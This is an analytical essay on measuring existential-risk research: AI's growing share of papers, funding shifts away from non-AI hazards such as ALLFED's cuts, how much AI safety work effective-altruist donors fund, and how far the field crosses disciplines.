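AI safety has grown more at the main machine-learning conferences, where its share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, according to *How much of ML research is about AI safety*.

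### Why these studies don't give AI's share

Calculating AI's share of existential-risk research requires counting the existential-risk documents about AI (*A*) and those about everything else (*H*). The studies above count a broader set of documents than *A*, and none of them counts *H*. ETO reports a share, but it divides AI safety articles by all AI research, most of which is about developing or applying AI systems. ETO's share could double even if AI's share of existential-risk research fell.

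Fast growth in *A* still matters, because AI's share can only stay the same if *H* grows just as fast. The Scopus count of AI safety papers more than quadrupled between 2022 and 2024, and research on supervolcanoes or nuclear winter is unlikely to have grown that much. But most of those AI safety papers would not have qualified for the survey by Jehn and colleagues, and the number that did qualify could have grown much more slowly.

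Part of the growth in any recent count also comes from a general rise in publishing, which increases the number of papers on almost every subject. The preprint server arXiv reported in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026) that its monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September.

General growth has a particularly strong effect on figures such as "81.58% of publications in the last five years". If a field's output grows at a steady rate *g* per year, the fraction of all its papers that date from the last *k* years is about

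1 − (1 + *g*)^(−*k*).

Output that doubles every two years grows by about 41% a year. The Scopus data cover about four and a half years from the start of 2021, so with *k* = 4.5 the formula gives 79%, almost the same as the percentage that Azmi and colleagues found. A field growing by 10% a year would have 35% of its papers in that period. A high percentage therefore shows that a field is growing quickly, but not that anything changed in a particular year, for which the yearly counts are much more useful.

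The number of AI safety papers more than quadrupled from 2022 to 2024, before the doubling on arXiv, so a general rise in publishing can't account for most of the increase. General growth will matter more in counts of papers from 2025 and 2026.

General growth in publishing would change AI's share only if papers on some hazards increased faster than papers on others, which may be the case. AI tools make papers quicker to write, and people who study AI may have adopted them sooner than people who study asteroid impacts. AI's share could then rise even if the number of researchers on each hazard and the hours they worked stayed the same.

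In the same announcement, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month from 1 October 2026, as a stopgap response to AI. The limit could distort counts in the opposite direction, because researchers who study AI use the site heavily, while those who study food security or nuclear policy publish mainly in journals and reports. A drop in AI preprints after that date might reflect the new limit rather than a loss of interest.

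### If other research shrinks

A decline in research on other hazards could also raise AI's share after 2023. The table starts from about 38 documents on AI and 112 on other subjects, roughly as in 2023, and applies hypothetical changes.

| Change since 2023 | AI documents | Other documents | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 112 | 25% |
| All research doubles | 76 | 224 | 25% |
| Only AI research doubles | 76 | 112 | 40% |
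| Other research halves | 38 | 56 | 40% |
| Authors of ten other papers switch to AI | 48 | 102 | 32% |

AI's share would rise from 25% to 40% if AI research doubled or if research on all other hazards halved. The difference matters for the complaint that AI crowds out other hazards, because the amount of work on them would be unchanged in the first case and cut in half in the second. Anyone who publishes a new share should therefore also publish the number of documents on each hazard.

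AI's share of papers rises more when researchers on other hazards switch to AI than when they stop publishing. If ten papers on other hazards were never written, AI's share would rise from 25% to 27%. If those ten were about AI instead, it would rise to 32%, because each switch adds an AI paper and removes one on something else.

### ALLFED's emergency appeal

There are signs that some research on non-AI hazards is shrinking. Florian Jehn, the main survey's lead author, wrote the July 2025 comment that likened the survey to a requiem. He reported that every researcher on non-AI catastrophes he had spoken to in the previous year or so was quite concerned about the future of the field. He asked two funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), to consider giving more to research on other hazards. He understood why people who think the danger from AI is very close would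 put it first, but he worried that in five years AI might have caused no catastrophe and most groups working on other hazards might have closed.

Jehn's employer, ALLFED, is one of the groups that lost funding. SFF had provided most of its funding for years. Denkenberger (2025) wrote in *ALLFED emergency appeal* that the organisation learned at the end of 2024 that it would get far less than it expected, because SFF was shifting its priorities towards AI safety. Without new money, ALLFED would have to cut its budget by half. It asked for $800,000 over 2025.

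Denkenberger, who co-founded ALLFED, said that AI safety should get more money in total than work on resilience to disasters, but that at recent funding levels an extra dollar for resilience does about as much good as one for AI safety. He also argued that AI makes other catastrophes more likely, for example by increasing nuclear tensions or making it easier to engineer a pandemic, so preparing for them is useful even to people who worry mainly about AI. By his account, ALLFED's yearly funding need was less than 1% of what effective altruists were giving to AI safety.

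Readers of the appeal asked why Open Philanthropy wasn't helping. ALLFED replied that several of the foundation's teams had discussed the request and concluded there was currently no fit. Open Philanthropy had paid for Jehn's survey, but ALLFED said it had never received a grant from the foundation and had never been told why. Open Philanthropy's turn towards AI therefore can't explain ALLFED's cuts, though it may explain why ALLFED had no other funder to turn to.

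The appeal did not prevent the cuts. In its highlights for 2025, ALLFED reported that it had halved its budget and reduced its team in June. It still had some support from SFF, and Longview Philanthropy was funding a project on US policy.

ALLFED's research output had not obviously fallen by then. It submitted 16 papers in 2024, and its 2025 highlights describe 16 studies on subjects from seaweed farming to frozen water pipes after a nuclear war. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, and much of the 2025 work must have begun before the cuts. Any drop would show up mainly in papers from 2026 and 2027.

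ALLFED is a large part of a small field, and says that its associates are four of the ten most prolific authors in the survey by Jehn and colleagues. Even so, its troubles alone would hardly change AI's share. Suppose ALLFED writes 15 of the field's 150 documents a year. If it wrote half as many and nothing else changed, AI's share would rise from 25% to about 26%. A large rise would require cuts across many groups.

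### How widely the money has moved

SFF's grants suggest that ALLFED's experience was part of a wider shift. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorted the 89 organisations that SFF recommended for funding that year, based on what their websites said about their recent work:

| Cause | Estimated funding | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $29.4 million | 86% |
| Biosecurity | $2.6 million | 7% |
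| Other global catastrophic risks | $0.16 million | 0.5% |
| Various | $2.1 million | 6% |

Some organisations work on more than one cause, so the amounts are midpoints between a low and a high estimate. The estimates range from $28.2 million to $30.6 million for AI, and from $30,000 to $292,000 for other catastrophic risks. Even the high estimate for other risks is less than 1% of the total.

The evidence for a change over time is weaker. According to the analysis, SFF used to spread its money more widely, including on nuclear risk and general resilience, but it gives no comparable breakdown of earlier years. It also reports that many former grantees have moved mainly to AI in the last year or two, which is the kind of switch that raises AI's share fastest. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute has also had to shrink, according to a forum commenter with ties to ALLFED.

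SFF expected to give another $10 million to $20 million in the main track of its 2026 round and to announce its recommendations in September. No similar breakdown of those grants seems available.

Other funds changed in 2026. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) reported that EA Funds, an effective-altruist grantmaker, had replaced its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund, which has a similar remit but a different team and scope. Longview Philanthropy was also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, which made grants on several catastrophic risks. That fund raised about $1.5 million from just over 2,000 donors in 2025, according to Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*.

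Giving What We Can, which advises donors, had relied on these two funds to distribute donations for reducing catastrophic risks. In 2026 it approached eight possible replacements or other evaluators, and only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was ready for assessment. Most or all of the money donors gave from October on might therefore not be distributed until 2027. Both closing funds planned a last round of grants in late 2026, so researchers have not yet felt the full effect.

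AI is only part of the reason that money for other hazards is short. *Here's the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up* reports that the Future Fund, which depended on money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, planned to spend about $10 million a year on reducing nuclear risk. That money never came because FTX collapsed in November 2022. Open Philanthropy then raised its standards for grants and concentrated on AI safety and biosecurity.

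Some new money has gone to nuclear risk since then. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund 2025 Impact Report* describes a new partnership of funders working on nuclear risk that received nearly 500 applications and gave $5.44 million to 12 projects, with a second call for proposals in spring 2026. The $5.44 million is more than 30 times what SFF gave to catastrophic risks other than AI and biosecurity in 2025, but less than a fifth of what it gave to AI. Many of the unfunded applications may have been weak, but the number of applications suggests that plenty of people would work on nuclear risk if they had funding.

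## Does AI work come mainly from institutions funded by effective altruists?

Most recent research on AI safety has no visible link to effective-altruist money. A 2026 study of safety papers at the three main machine-learning conferences found that about a quarter had a link to a well-known AI safety organisation or funder, and about 5% credited Open Philanthropy. The share was probably higher in the 2010s, when few people worked on the subject. Nobody seems to have done a similar count for AI papers in the existential-risk literature, which critics such as Cremer and Kemp mostly have in mind.

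### Three meanings of "EA-funded"

An EA-funded institution is a research body that gets a substantial part of its money from effective-altruist donors. A single paper can be EA-funded in at least three ways:

- by employer, if an author works at an EA-funded institution
- by grant, if the acknowledgments credit an effective-altruist donor
- by fellowship, if an author did the work on a training programme that such donors pay for.

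Suppose three people write a paper on detecting deception in AI systems. Two are a doctoral student and her supervisor at a state university, who thank a government agency for the grant that covered her salary and the computing costs. The third is a recent graduate who ran some of the experiments during a three-month fellowship funded by effective altruists and has since joined the same university. The paper counts as EA-funded if fellowships are included, but not if only employers and grants are.

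Small changes to the example would change how the paper is classified. If the supervisor had also thanked Open Philanthropy for $5,000 of computing time, the paper would be EA-funded by grant, even though the government paid for nearly all of it. If the graduate had instead taken a job at ALLFED and listed it as her affiliation, the paper would be EA-funded by employer, even though ALLFED had paid for none of the work. Splitting the credit equally among authors would make the classification less sensitive to such changes, and the original paper would then be one-third EA-funded.

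Papers are just as mixed in their affiliations and funding. The main survey by Jehn and colleagues has nine authors. Two work at ALLFED, three at the Cambridge centre and one at PIBBSS, an interdisciplinary AI safety organisation. The other three work at universities and a radio astronomy institute. Open Philanthropy supported the study, but one author also had funding from the European Research Council.

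Whether an institution counts as EA-funded can also change over time. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset of grants and events from 2005 to June 2026, records that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in March 2017. OpenAI was then a young non-profit, and it was reasonable to call it EA-funded. Hardly anyone would call it that now that it is one of the largest AI companies. A count that covers both periods needs to classify each institution year by year.

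### Open Philanthropy's new name

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 and kept the same mission (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) describes its role as a funder and an adviser to many donors.

The organisation began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the organisation had directed more than $4 billion of the couple's donations to global health, animal rights, AI safety, the effective-altruism community and other causes.

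The name change complicates future counts because a search of acknowledgments now has to include both names. Papers from before the change, and probably some from after it, credit Open Philanthropy. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* also reports that the organisation now gives through 13 funds that take money from several donors. A grant from one of these funds may therefore come partly from people who don't consider themselves effective altruists.

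### Who writes the existential-risk papers

Many of the most prolific authors in the survey by Jehn and colleagues work at ALLFED, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute or the Cambridge centre, or worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford until it closed. But a small group dominates only the foundations and food-security clusters, not the AI cluster, which weakens the claim that a few institutes produce the field's AI research.

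The survey measured concentration by comparing the number of different authors in a cluster with the number of documents. This measure is rough because it depends on how many people write each paper. If 50 people each write one paper alone, the cluster has one author per document. If the same 50 people write 50 papers in teams of four, the ratio is the same, but each person has worked on an average of four papers. If AI papers have more co-authors than philosophical papers on the foundations of the field, the ratio makes the AI cluster look less concentrated than it is.

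Authors at many different universities might also all have grants from the same foundation. The survey's result is therefore good evidence that the AI cluster has a wide range of authors, but much weaker evidence that it has a wide range of donors.

Across the field as a whole, authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contribute around 60% of publications. Authors in Germany, Australia and Canada also contribute a substantial number, but very few authors work outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Jehn and colleagues point out that the field's conferences take place almost exclusively in the US and the UK, which makes it hard for people elsewhere to take part.

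Critics who say the field is based in a few places are therefore partly right. But the 60% figure covers all hazards, not just AI, and every university and institute in two large research nations, whether or not they have ties to effective altruism. It can't be used to determine who funds AI papers.

### Why databases can't settle the question

OpenAlex mainly records universities and doesn't divide them into institutes. It lists a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute under the University of Oxford, just as it does a paper by an Oxford engineer with no connection to effective altruism.

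Donors have also set up centres inside universities. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* reports that Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years in 2019 to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. It had earlier given $5.6 million to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. Classifying institutions by university name alone would mean either counting all of Georgetown and Berkeley as EA-funded or leaving out both centres.

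The databases' funder records are incomplete too. *Coverage and Quality of OpenAlex Funding Data* notes that OpenAlex added funder records only in May 2023, about a year before Jehn and colleagues ran their search.

The best test of these records uses papers whose funder is already known. De Jonge and Kramer's *Funding metadata in OpenAlex* (2026) returns to a set of 5,004 papers that the Dutch Research Council had funded. In 2022 the two researchers had looked these papers up in Crossref, the registry where publishers deposit details of their articles and one of OpenAlex's sources. They found:

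- some funding information for 67% of the papers
- the council's name for 53%
- the council's identification number for 45%.

The three commercial databases in the comparison, Web of Science, Scopus and Dimensions, had funding information for up to 1,000 papers that had none in Crossref. Even the most complete of them lacked it for roughly one paper in eight.

OpenAlex has since improved. In March 2026, one of the researchers, posting as MsPhelps (2026), reported that it now performed as well as Scopus on the Dutch papers and only slightly worse than Dimensions.

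Gaps like these make any funder look less important than it is. If a database names the right funder on a fraction *r* of the papers that the funder supported, and never names it wrongly, then

observed share = *r* × true share.

With *r* = 0.53, a donor that had funded 40% of AI papers would appear to have funded 21%.

The value of *r* for effective-altruist donors is unknown, but it is probably lower than for the Dutch council. A national research council makes thousands of grants and has a standard identification number, whereas a private donor may pay a researcher's salary for a year without asking to be acknowledged. Some large funders now send their records directly to the databases, but this helps only if the relevant donors do the same. *Open funding metadata* compares 20 funders that send records to both OpenAlex and a similar catalogue, OpenAIRE.

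### Machine-learning conference papers

The 2026 conference study avoided these records by searching the papers themselves. It appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum and covers every paper that three conferences accepted: ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026, and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A large language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each title and abstract and put the paper in one of four classes:

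- AI safety, meaning risks from advanced AI and from systems that don't do what people intend
- truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities.

Of 55,794 papers, 2,328 (4.2%) were about AI safety.

| Year | AI safety's share | AI safety papers | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
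| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

To find links to organisations, the researchers then compiled a list of AI safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and searched for these names on each safety paper's first page and in its acknowledgments. The language model checked every match and classified it as an author's affiliation, an acknowledgment or a passing mention. It also identified the organisation that had probably led the work. A company counted as the leader only if its own staff led the paper, so a single Google DeepMind author in a university team was not enough. Fellowships counted even if they appeared only in the acknowledgments.

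This method covers all three meanings of "EA-funded", but the list is much broader than effective altruism. It includes Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mila, a large AI institute in Montreal.

About 600 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers with available text (26%) had a confirmed link to something on the list. MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, led the most papers (48), followed by Mila (46) and Google DeepMind (42). Mila's count is too high relative to those for companies, because the model applied a looser standard when naming non-commercial organisations as leaders.

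Open Philanthropy was the most common philanthropic funder, credited in 120 papers, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 for the Future of Life Institute. At most 138 papers, or 6% of the total, credited any of the three.

These results support critics' claim that Open Philanthropy is by far the leading philanthropic donor, but it is credited in only about one safety paper in 20.

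The share of safety papers with a link to a listed organisation or funder fell from 56% in 2019 (five of nine papers) to 16% in 2026 (150 of the 954 papers with available text). The number of papers with a link grew 30-fold, while the number without one grew about 200-fold.

Nine papers are too few to say much about 2019, since five of nine is consistent with an underlying share anywhere from about 20% to 85%. The average for all years before 2026 is a better starting point. If about 450 of the 600 linked papers came out in those years, they made up about a third of the 1,329 safety papers. The fall from a third to 16% is too large to be due to chance.

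### How wrong could the conference figures be?

The study missed some links because it checked only the listed organisations, the first page and the beginning of the acknowledgments. The researchers estimate that it overlooked around 10% of affiliations. If it missed a tenth of all links, the true number would be about 670, or 29% of the papers.

The conclusion would change only if far more links were missing. The study would need to have overlooked nearly half of all links for half of the papers to have one. Even under the harsher assumption that it detected Open Philanthropy's grants only as often as Crossref named the Dutch council, the foundation would have supported only about 230 papers, or 10%.

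However, the 26% figure overstates the role of effective-altruist money because it includes AI companies. Google DeepMind is an affiliation on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. If these were all different papers with no other link, removing them would leave about 370, or 16% of the total. The real figure is probably somewhat higher, because company researchers often mentor people on fellowships, so some papers will have both kinds of link.

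The fall in 2026 may be partly an artefact. These conferences review papers anonymously, so early versions have no affiliations or acknowledgments. The study had only some of the full texts for ICML 2026. If any of those were anonymous versions, the study could not have found their links.

The wide definition of safety matters more. The largest subjects in the study are explaining what happens inside AI models, known as interpretability (657 papers), training models to behave as people intend (457), and making models resist deliberately misleading inputs (298). Many researchers would do this work even if they had no concern about extinction. Only 34 papers are about AI systems that scheme or deceive, and nine are about controlling a system that may be untrustworthy.

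Effective-altruist donors probably care more about the narrower topics, so their share of work on catastrophic risk could be much higher than 26%. If half of the 2,300 papers were relevant to catastrophe, and these included 500 of the 600 linked to them, the share would be 43%. These proportions are invented, and the study doesn't score papers by their relevance to existential risk. The researchers tried to do so with a language model but judged the results poor, and they note that people also disagree about which papers are relevant.

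The study probably also understates the movement's role because it draws on conference papers, which leaves out the forum posts, workshop papers and reports that make up a large part of AI safety research. Conferences also publish little on policy, and the study includes just 26 such papers. Most of the AI cluster in the survey by Jehn and colleagues is philosophical, social and political work that wouldn't appear at a machine-learning conference. The study is therefore good evidence about mainstream technical research but provides little evidence about the papers that cite Bostrom.

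### Counts that start from organisations

An older count, Riedel and Deibel's 2020 *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (TAI means "transformative AI"), gives a very different impression. One of their main aims was to help donors assess AI safety organisations. They tried to find everything that 17 organisations had published in conventional formats since 2016, and found about 360 items. The organisations included research institutes such as the Future of Humanity Institute and CHAI, but also the companies DeepMind and OpenAI.

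They assigned a paper to an organisation if an author listed it as an affiliation or the paper acknowledged funding from it. In a few cases they relied on what the organisation told them. When several organisations had contributed, each got an equal share of the credit.

In the database, 73 of the 92 technical papers from 2019 (79%) came from the 17 organisations, as did 50 of the 82 from 2020 (61%). Neither percentage fairly represents the field, because Riedel and Deibel asked these organisations for their publications but found other people's work mainly through review articles. They also warned that they had probably missed many papers from 2020 because organisations had not yet recorded them.

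A machine-learning researcher objected to this in the comments. The database listed one paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues but omitted another from the same year that had the same first author and four times as many citations. The main difference was that the first paper had co-authors at DeepMind. The commenter thought this bias was particularly unfair to junior doctoral students.

Riedel accepted that the database favoured safety organisations and that researchers outside them were hard to track. But he defended the rule that a paper must be motivated by the safety of transformative AI, arguing that far too many papers are merely relevant to it. The commenter replied that judging motivation could make the bias worse, since readers may rely on an organisation's reputation to guess why someone wrote a paper. Riedel agreed that this could happen.

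The answer depends partly on which papers count as AI safety research. If only papers motivated by safety count, most will come from organisations that exist to do that research. A broader rule also includes university researchers who would have done the work anyway. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, by technicalities, took the broader view and estimated, to within a factor of about ten, that academics in neighbouring areas had contributed at least as much as effective altruists. The writer was confident that the academic contribution was notable, but not about its size.

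Estimates of staff have the same weakness as the 2020 database. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people work full-time in technical AI safety and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The author searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then estimated their staff from their websites. The post lists 70 technical organisations, three of which have closed. The text gives 629 technical workers, which matches the sum of the table's rows, but the total printed in the table is 645. For non-technical work, the text gives 49 organisations and 500 workers, while the table gives 45 and 489.

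The tables don't record who pays these people, but they show that some of them aren't employed mainly by effective altruists. About 136 work for government bodies, mostly the UK's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office. Another 110 work at Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. These two groups make up 23% of the total. Some of the others work in university groups, which may have grants from several sources.

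Commenters thought the estimates were too low overall. One, from CHAI, said the centre had about 18 technical staff rather than 10, and the list left out many Chinese groups and academics who don't call their work AI safety. Another, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, thought the centre's figure of 25 was too high because perhaps only a quarter of its work was relevant. Leaving out academics is the bigger problem for this question because it makes specialist organisations look more dominant than they are.

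### Where the money comes from

Grant records show that AI safety depended heavily on Open Philanthropy and now depends on it less. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, Open Philanthropy's spending on technical AI safety rose from $1.2 million in 2015 to $43.2 million in 2017, though most of the 2017 figure was its grant to OpenAI. Spending peaked at $81.7 million in 2021. No other funder spent nearly as much in those years.

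Government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023. The dataset lists about $764 million in individual grants over the whole period. The UK's AI Security Institute accounts for $159 million and ARIA, a British research agency, for $74 million. Together with smaller amounts from Canada, Australia and the US National Science Foundation, these grants make up about 40% of the total.

These sums leave out donors' pledges and any spending the dataset's author could not trace to a particular grant. They also measure money rather than papers, and a pound given to the AI Security Institute may produce fewer publications than a pound given to a university, because the institute spends much of its budget on testing models for the government. Still, the timing fits the conference study, in which the number of papers without a link to a listed organisation rose fastest after 2023.

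### Influence without a grant

People can shape a field without paying for its papers. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines how effective altruists, longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future) and existential-risk researchers built a community around AI safety. It covers four activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

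They introduce the subject with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows online debates about how to do the most good, and decides to work on risks from AI. After graduating, the student takes a job building language models at a technology company. If the student later wrote a safety paper there, it would not be EA-funded through an employer, grant or fellowship, but the movement would have strongly influenced its subject.

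Ahmed and colleagues argue that people from this community have spread through industry, universities and policy organisations, and so continue to influence how others discuss AI. If they are right, the conference study understates the movement's influence, and the fall in the share of linked papers might be a sign of its success. Early donors may have paid for the forums, courses and fellowships that later attracted people on ordinary salaries to the subject.

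The argument is plausible but hard to test. Ahmed and colleagues described one community in depth and deliberately left out parallel ones, so their study can't show how many AI safety researchers came to the subject through that community. It is also hard to tell from the papers, because someone who took up the subject after using ChatGPT in 2023 would write much the same kind of paper as someone who had read *Superintelligence* in a student group.

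The worry that AI safety researchers form a closed circle doesn't depend on funding either. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites Ahmed and colleagues on the community's reliance on trust and reputation, and on the large influence that a fairly small group has on policy. It proposes that researchers publish their materials and document their methods so that outsiders can check their claims, which would be useful however many of the papers effective altruists had funded.

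### AI papers with EA money, and EA money for AI papers

The claim that most AI research is EA-funded is different from the claim that most EA-funded research is about AI. Either can be true without the other. Suppose a field has 400 papers, a quarter of them on AI:

| Subject | EA-funded | Not EA-funded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Other hazards | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| All | 90 | 310 | 400 |

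In this invented field, EA donors fund 30% of AI papers, and 33% of the papers they fund are about AI, so both claims are false. The donors still favour AI slightly, because they fund only 20% of the other papers. Without the EA-funded papers, AI's share of the field would fall from 25% to 23% (70 of 310 papers).

Effective-altruist money could also make the field less focused on AI. If donors had funded 20 of the AI papers and 90 of the others, AI's share without the funded papers would be 80 out of 290, or 28%. This assumes that, without the donors, nobody would have written the papers they funded and everyone else would still have written theirs.

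ALLFED is a reason to take the second possibility seriously. Its researchers, who work mainly on food security, are among the most prolific in the survey, and for years most of their funding came from SFF. Excluding their papers would slightly raise AI's share.

EA-funded research as a whole is also not mostly about AI, since Open Philanthropy has spent so much on global health and animals. SFF's recent grants are more concentrated on AI, but most of the papers in the survey date from when SFF still spread its money more widely.

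## Has AI risk research spread across academic disciplines?

Papers on AI as an existential risk appear in journals of computing, philosophy, ethics and even religion. There is much less evidence that people from different disciplines co-write them, or that their arguments make much use of social science. The spread across disciplines matters to the dispute over why AI gets so much attention, because critics could more easily attribute that attention to the interests of founders and donors if the subject had stayed within a few institutes.

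A subject can spread across disciplines in three ways:

- by venue, when papers appear in the journals and conferences of many disciplines
- by co-authorship, when people from different disciplines write papers together
- by content, when the arguments use the findings and methods of several disciplines.

Research on AI risk can appear in the journals of several disciplines without researchers from those disciplines working together or exchanging ideas. For example, a philosopher might write about the goals of AI systems in a philosophy journal, and an engineer might write about the same problem in a computing journal without having read the philosopher. Counting journals can also miss work that does cross disciplines. If a lawyer and a programmer published all their joint work in one AI journal, the count would not show their collaboration.

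### Where the papers appear

No journal covers the whole field of existential and global catastrophic risk, according to Jehn and colleagues. Two of the most common journals in their dataset, *Futures* and *AI & Society*, serve different groups of researchers. In their breakdown by cluster, *Futures* appeared only in the foundations cluster, and *AI & Society* only in the clusters on AI and on reasoning and risk. Jehn and colleagues recommend creating new conferences, and possibly new journals, where researchers on any hazard could publish.

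The division isn't strict. For example, Alexey Turchin's 2019 paper on when AI could become catastrophically dangerous appeared in *Futures*. The clustering may have grouped the paper with general work on existential risk, or left it out.

A more recent review looks only at AI. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, examined the assumptions behind claims that AI could escape human control. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science for documents that combined AI with "existential risk", "catastrophic risk" or "human extinction", or that mentioned uncontrollable or rogue AI. They narrowed the results in four steps:

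1. The search found 233 documents, 159 in Scopus and 74 in Web of Science.
2. Removing duplicates left 188.
3. After checking the abstracts, they kept 110 to read in full. At least two of the three authors read each paper.
4. They dropped another 29 that did not meet their criteria, which left 81.

Papers qualified if they were in English and focused mainly on existential risk, particularly the role of AI. The survey's AI cluster, which covers more than existential risk, has roughly 275 documents, more than three times the 81 papers that qualified.

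The authors work at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, and one also works at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland. Germany's federal research ministry funded their review of existential risk from AI. *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence*, a web page from ITAS, the Karlsruhe institute that assesses the social effects of technology, describes the wider project. The project ran from 2024 to 2025, with plans for interviews and a Delphi survey, in which experts answer questions over several rounds. The authors concluded that the scenarios they reviewed were closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible futures that policymakers should prioritise.

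Bareis and colleagues do not break down the 81 papers by journal or affiliation. However, their discussion draws on 31 papers that evidently belong to the 81, and the reference list shows where these appeared:

| Type of venue | Papers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and AI | 10 | *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, *Artificial Life*, three conferences |
| Philosophy and ethics | 9 | *Synthese*, *Inquiry*, *Philosophical Studies*, *Bioethics* |
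| *AI & Society* | 6 | |
| Religion and science | 2 | *Zygon*, *Scientia et Fides* |
| Other | 4 | *Futures*, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, two book chapters |

Bareis and colleagues describe the people who write this literature as mostly computer scientists and engineers, and elsewhere as computer scientists and some analytic philosophers. The table fits the second description better, since only about a third of the 31 papers come from computing venues and slightly more from journals of philosophy, ethics or religion.

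These 31 papers are not a random sample, because they were chosen to illustrate particular points. If the other 50 all came from computing venues, computing would account for 60 of the 81, or 74%. The *Full list of literature corpus* (2025) has been published, so someone could complete the table in an afternoon.

A journal's subject is also only a rough guide to its authors' training. One of the best-known surveys of responses to catastrophic AI risk, by Sotala and Yampolskiy, appeared in the physics journal *Physica Scripta*, but that doesn't mean physicists have taken up AI risk. One person can also make a literature look more widespread than it is. Leonard Dung wrote three of the 31 papers, each in a different journal.

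A search for "AI risk" in general finds work from a much wider range of disciplines. Another 2026 review, on how scholars understand that term, also covers 81 studies. *Supplementary Materials (AI Risk)* lists them: 60 journal articles, 18 conference papers, two book chapters and one preprint. They include four articles each from the *European Journal of Risk Regulation* and the *Journal of Risk Research*, and others from law reviews and journals of psychology, media studies and public administration. *AI & Society* is the most common journal, with seven articles, which range from the risks of artificial general intelligence to a study of what Europeans think about regulating AI.

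Judging by their titles, only about nine of these 81 studies are mainly about catastrophic risk or very advanced AI. A dozen concern the European Union's AI Act, which sets stricter rules for AI systems that pose higher risks. Many lawyers now write about "AI risk", but mostly because legislation uses the term. Their papers show that AI regulation is an active area of law, but provide little evidence of whether lawyers worry about human extinction.

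### Who works with whom

The main evidence on co-authorship concerns AI safety and AI ethics, the study of problems such as bias, unfair decisions and lack of accountability. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) covers 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025. Nine were general conferences on AI or language processing, and three specialised in ethics, fairness or security.

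Researchers searched 102,329 papers for 114 phrases typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research. A language model then removed papers that weren't mainly about either subject, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Of these papers, 2,874 contained only safety phrases, 2,959 only ethics phrases and 609 both.

They then linked authors who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were within either safety or ethics, and call the structure "deeply insular". If two groups of similar size chose co-authors without regard to field, about half of collaborations would fall within one group, so these researchers seem to strongly prefer co-authors from their own field.

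Of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers, 51% had used phrases from both the safety and ethics lists, 27% only safety phrases, and 22% only ethics phrases. That overlap makes the field hard to call insular, although the phrase lists exaggerate it. The safety list includes words as general as "testing" and "validation", so someone who tests hiring software for racial bias could easily be counted as working on both subjects.

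Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they treated these mixed authors when they calculated the 83.1%. They also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations, and 68.2% of ethics researchers', were with their own group. For every 100 links between the groups, these figures imply 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics, so the share within a group is

(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%.

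The match suggests that Roytburg and Miller used only two groups. Authors who have written only safety papers can't have collaborated with authors who have written only ethics papers, because the joint paper would have to be both. The links between the groups must therefore involve people who have written both kinds of paper, whom Roytburg and Miller assigned to one group or the other. Many of the collaborations counted as within one field may also involve people who have worked in both.

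Some of the apparent preference also comes from the method. Co-authors share at least one paper, and that paper helps determine both of their labels. Suppose every author has three papers, each equally likely to be about safety or ethics, and belongs to whichever field has the majority. Take two authors who share one paper, on safety. Each has a 3/4 chance of counting as a safety researcher, because only one of the other two papers needs to be about safety. The chance that they have the same label is

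(3/4)² + (1/4)² = 62.5%.

In this example, 62.5% of collaborations are within a single field, even though nobody prefers to work that way. Two people who have written all their papers together always have the same label.

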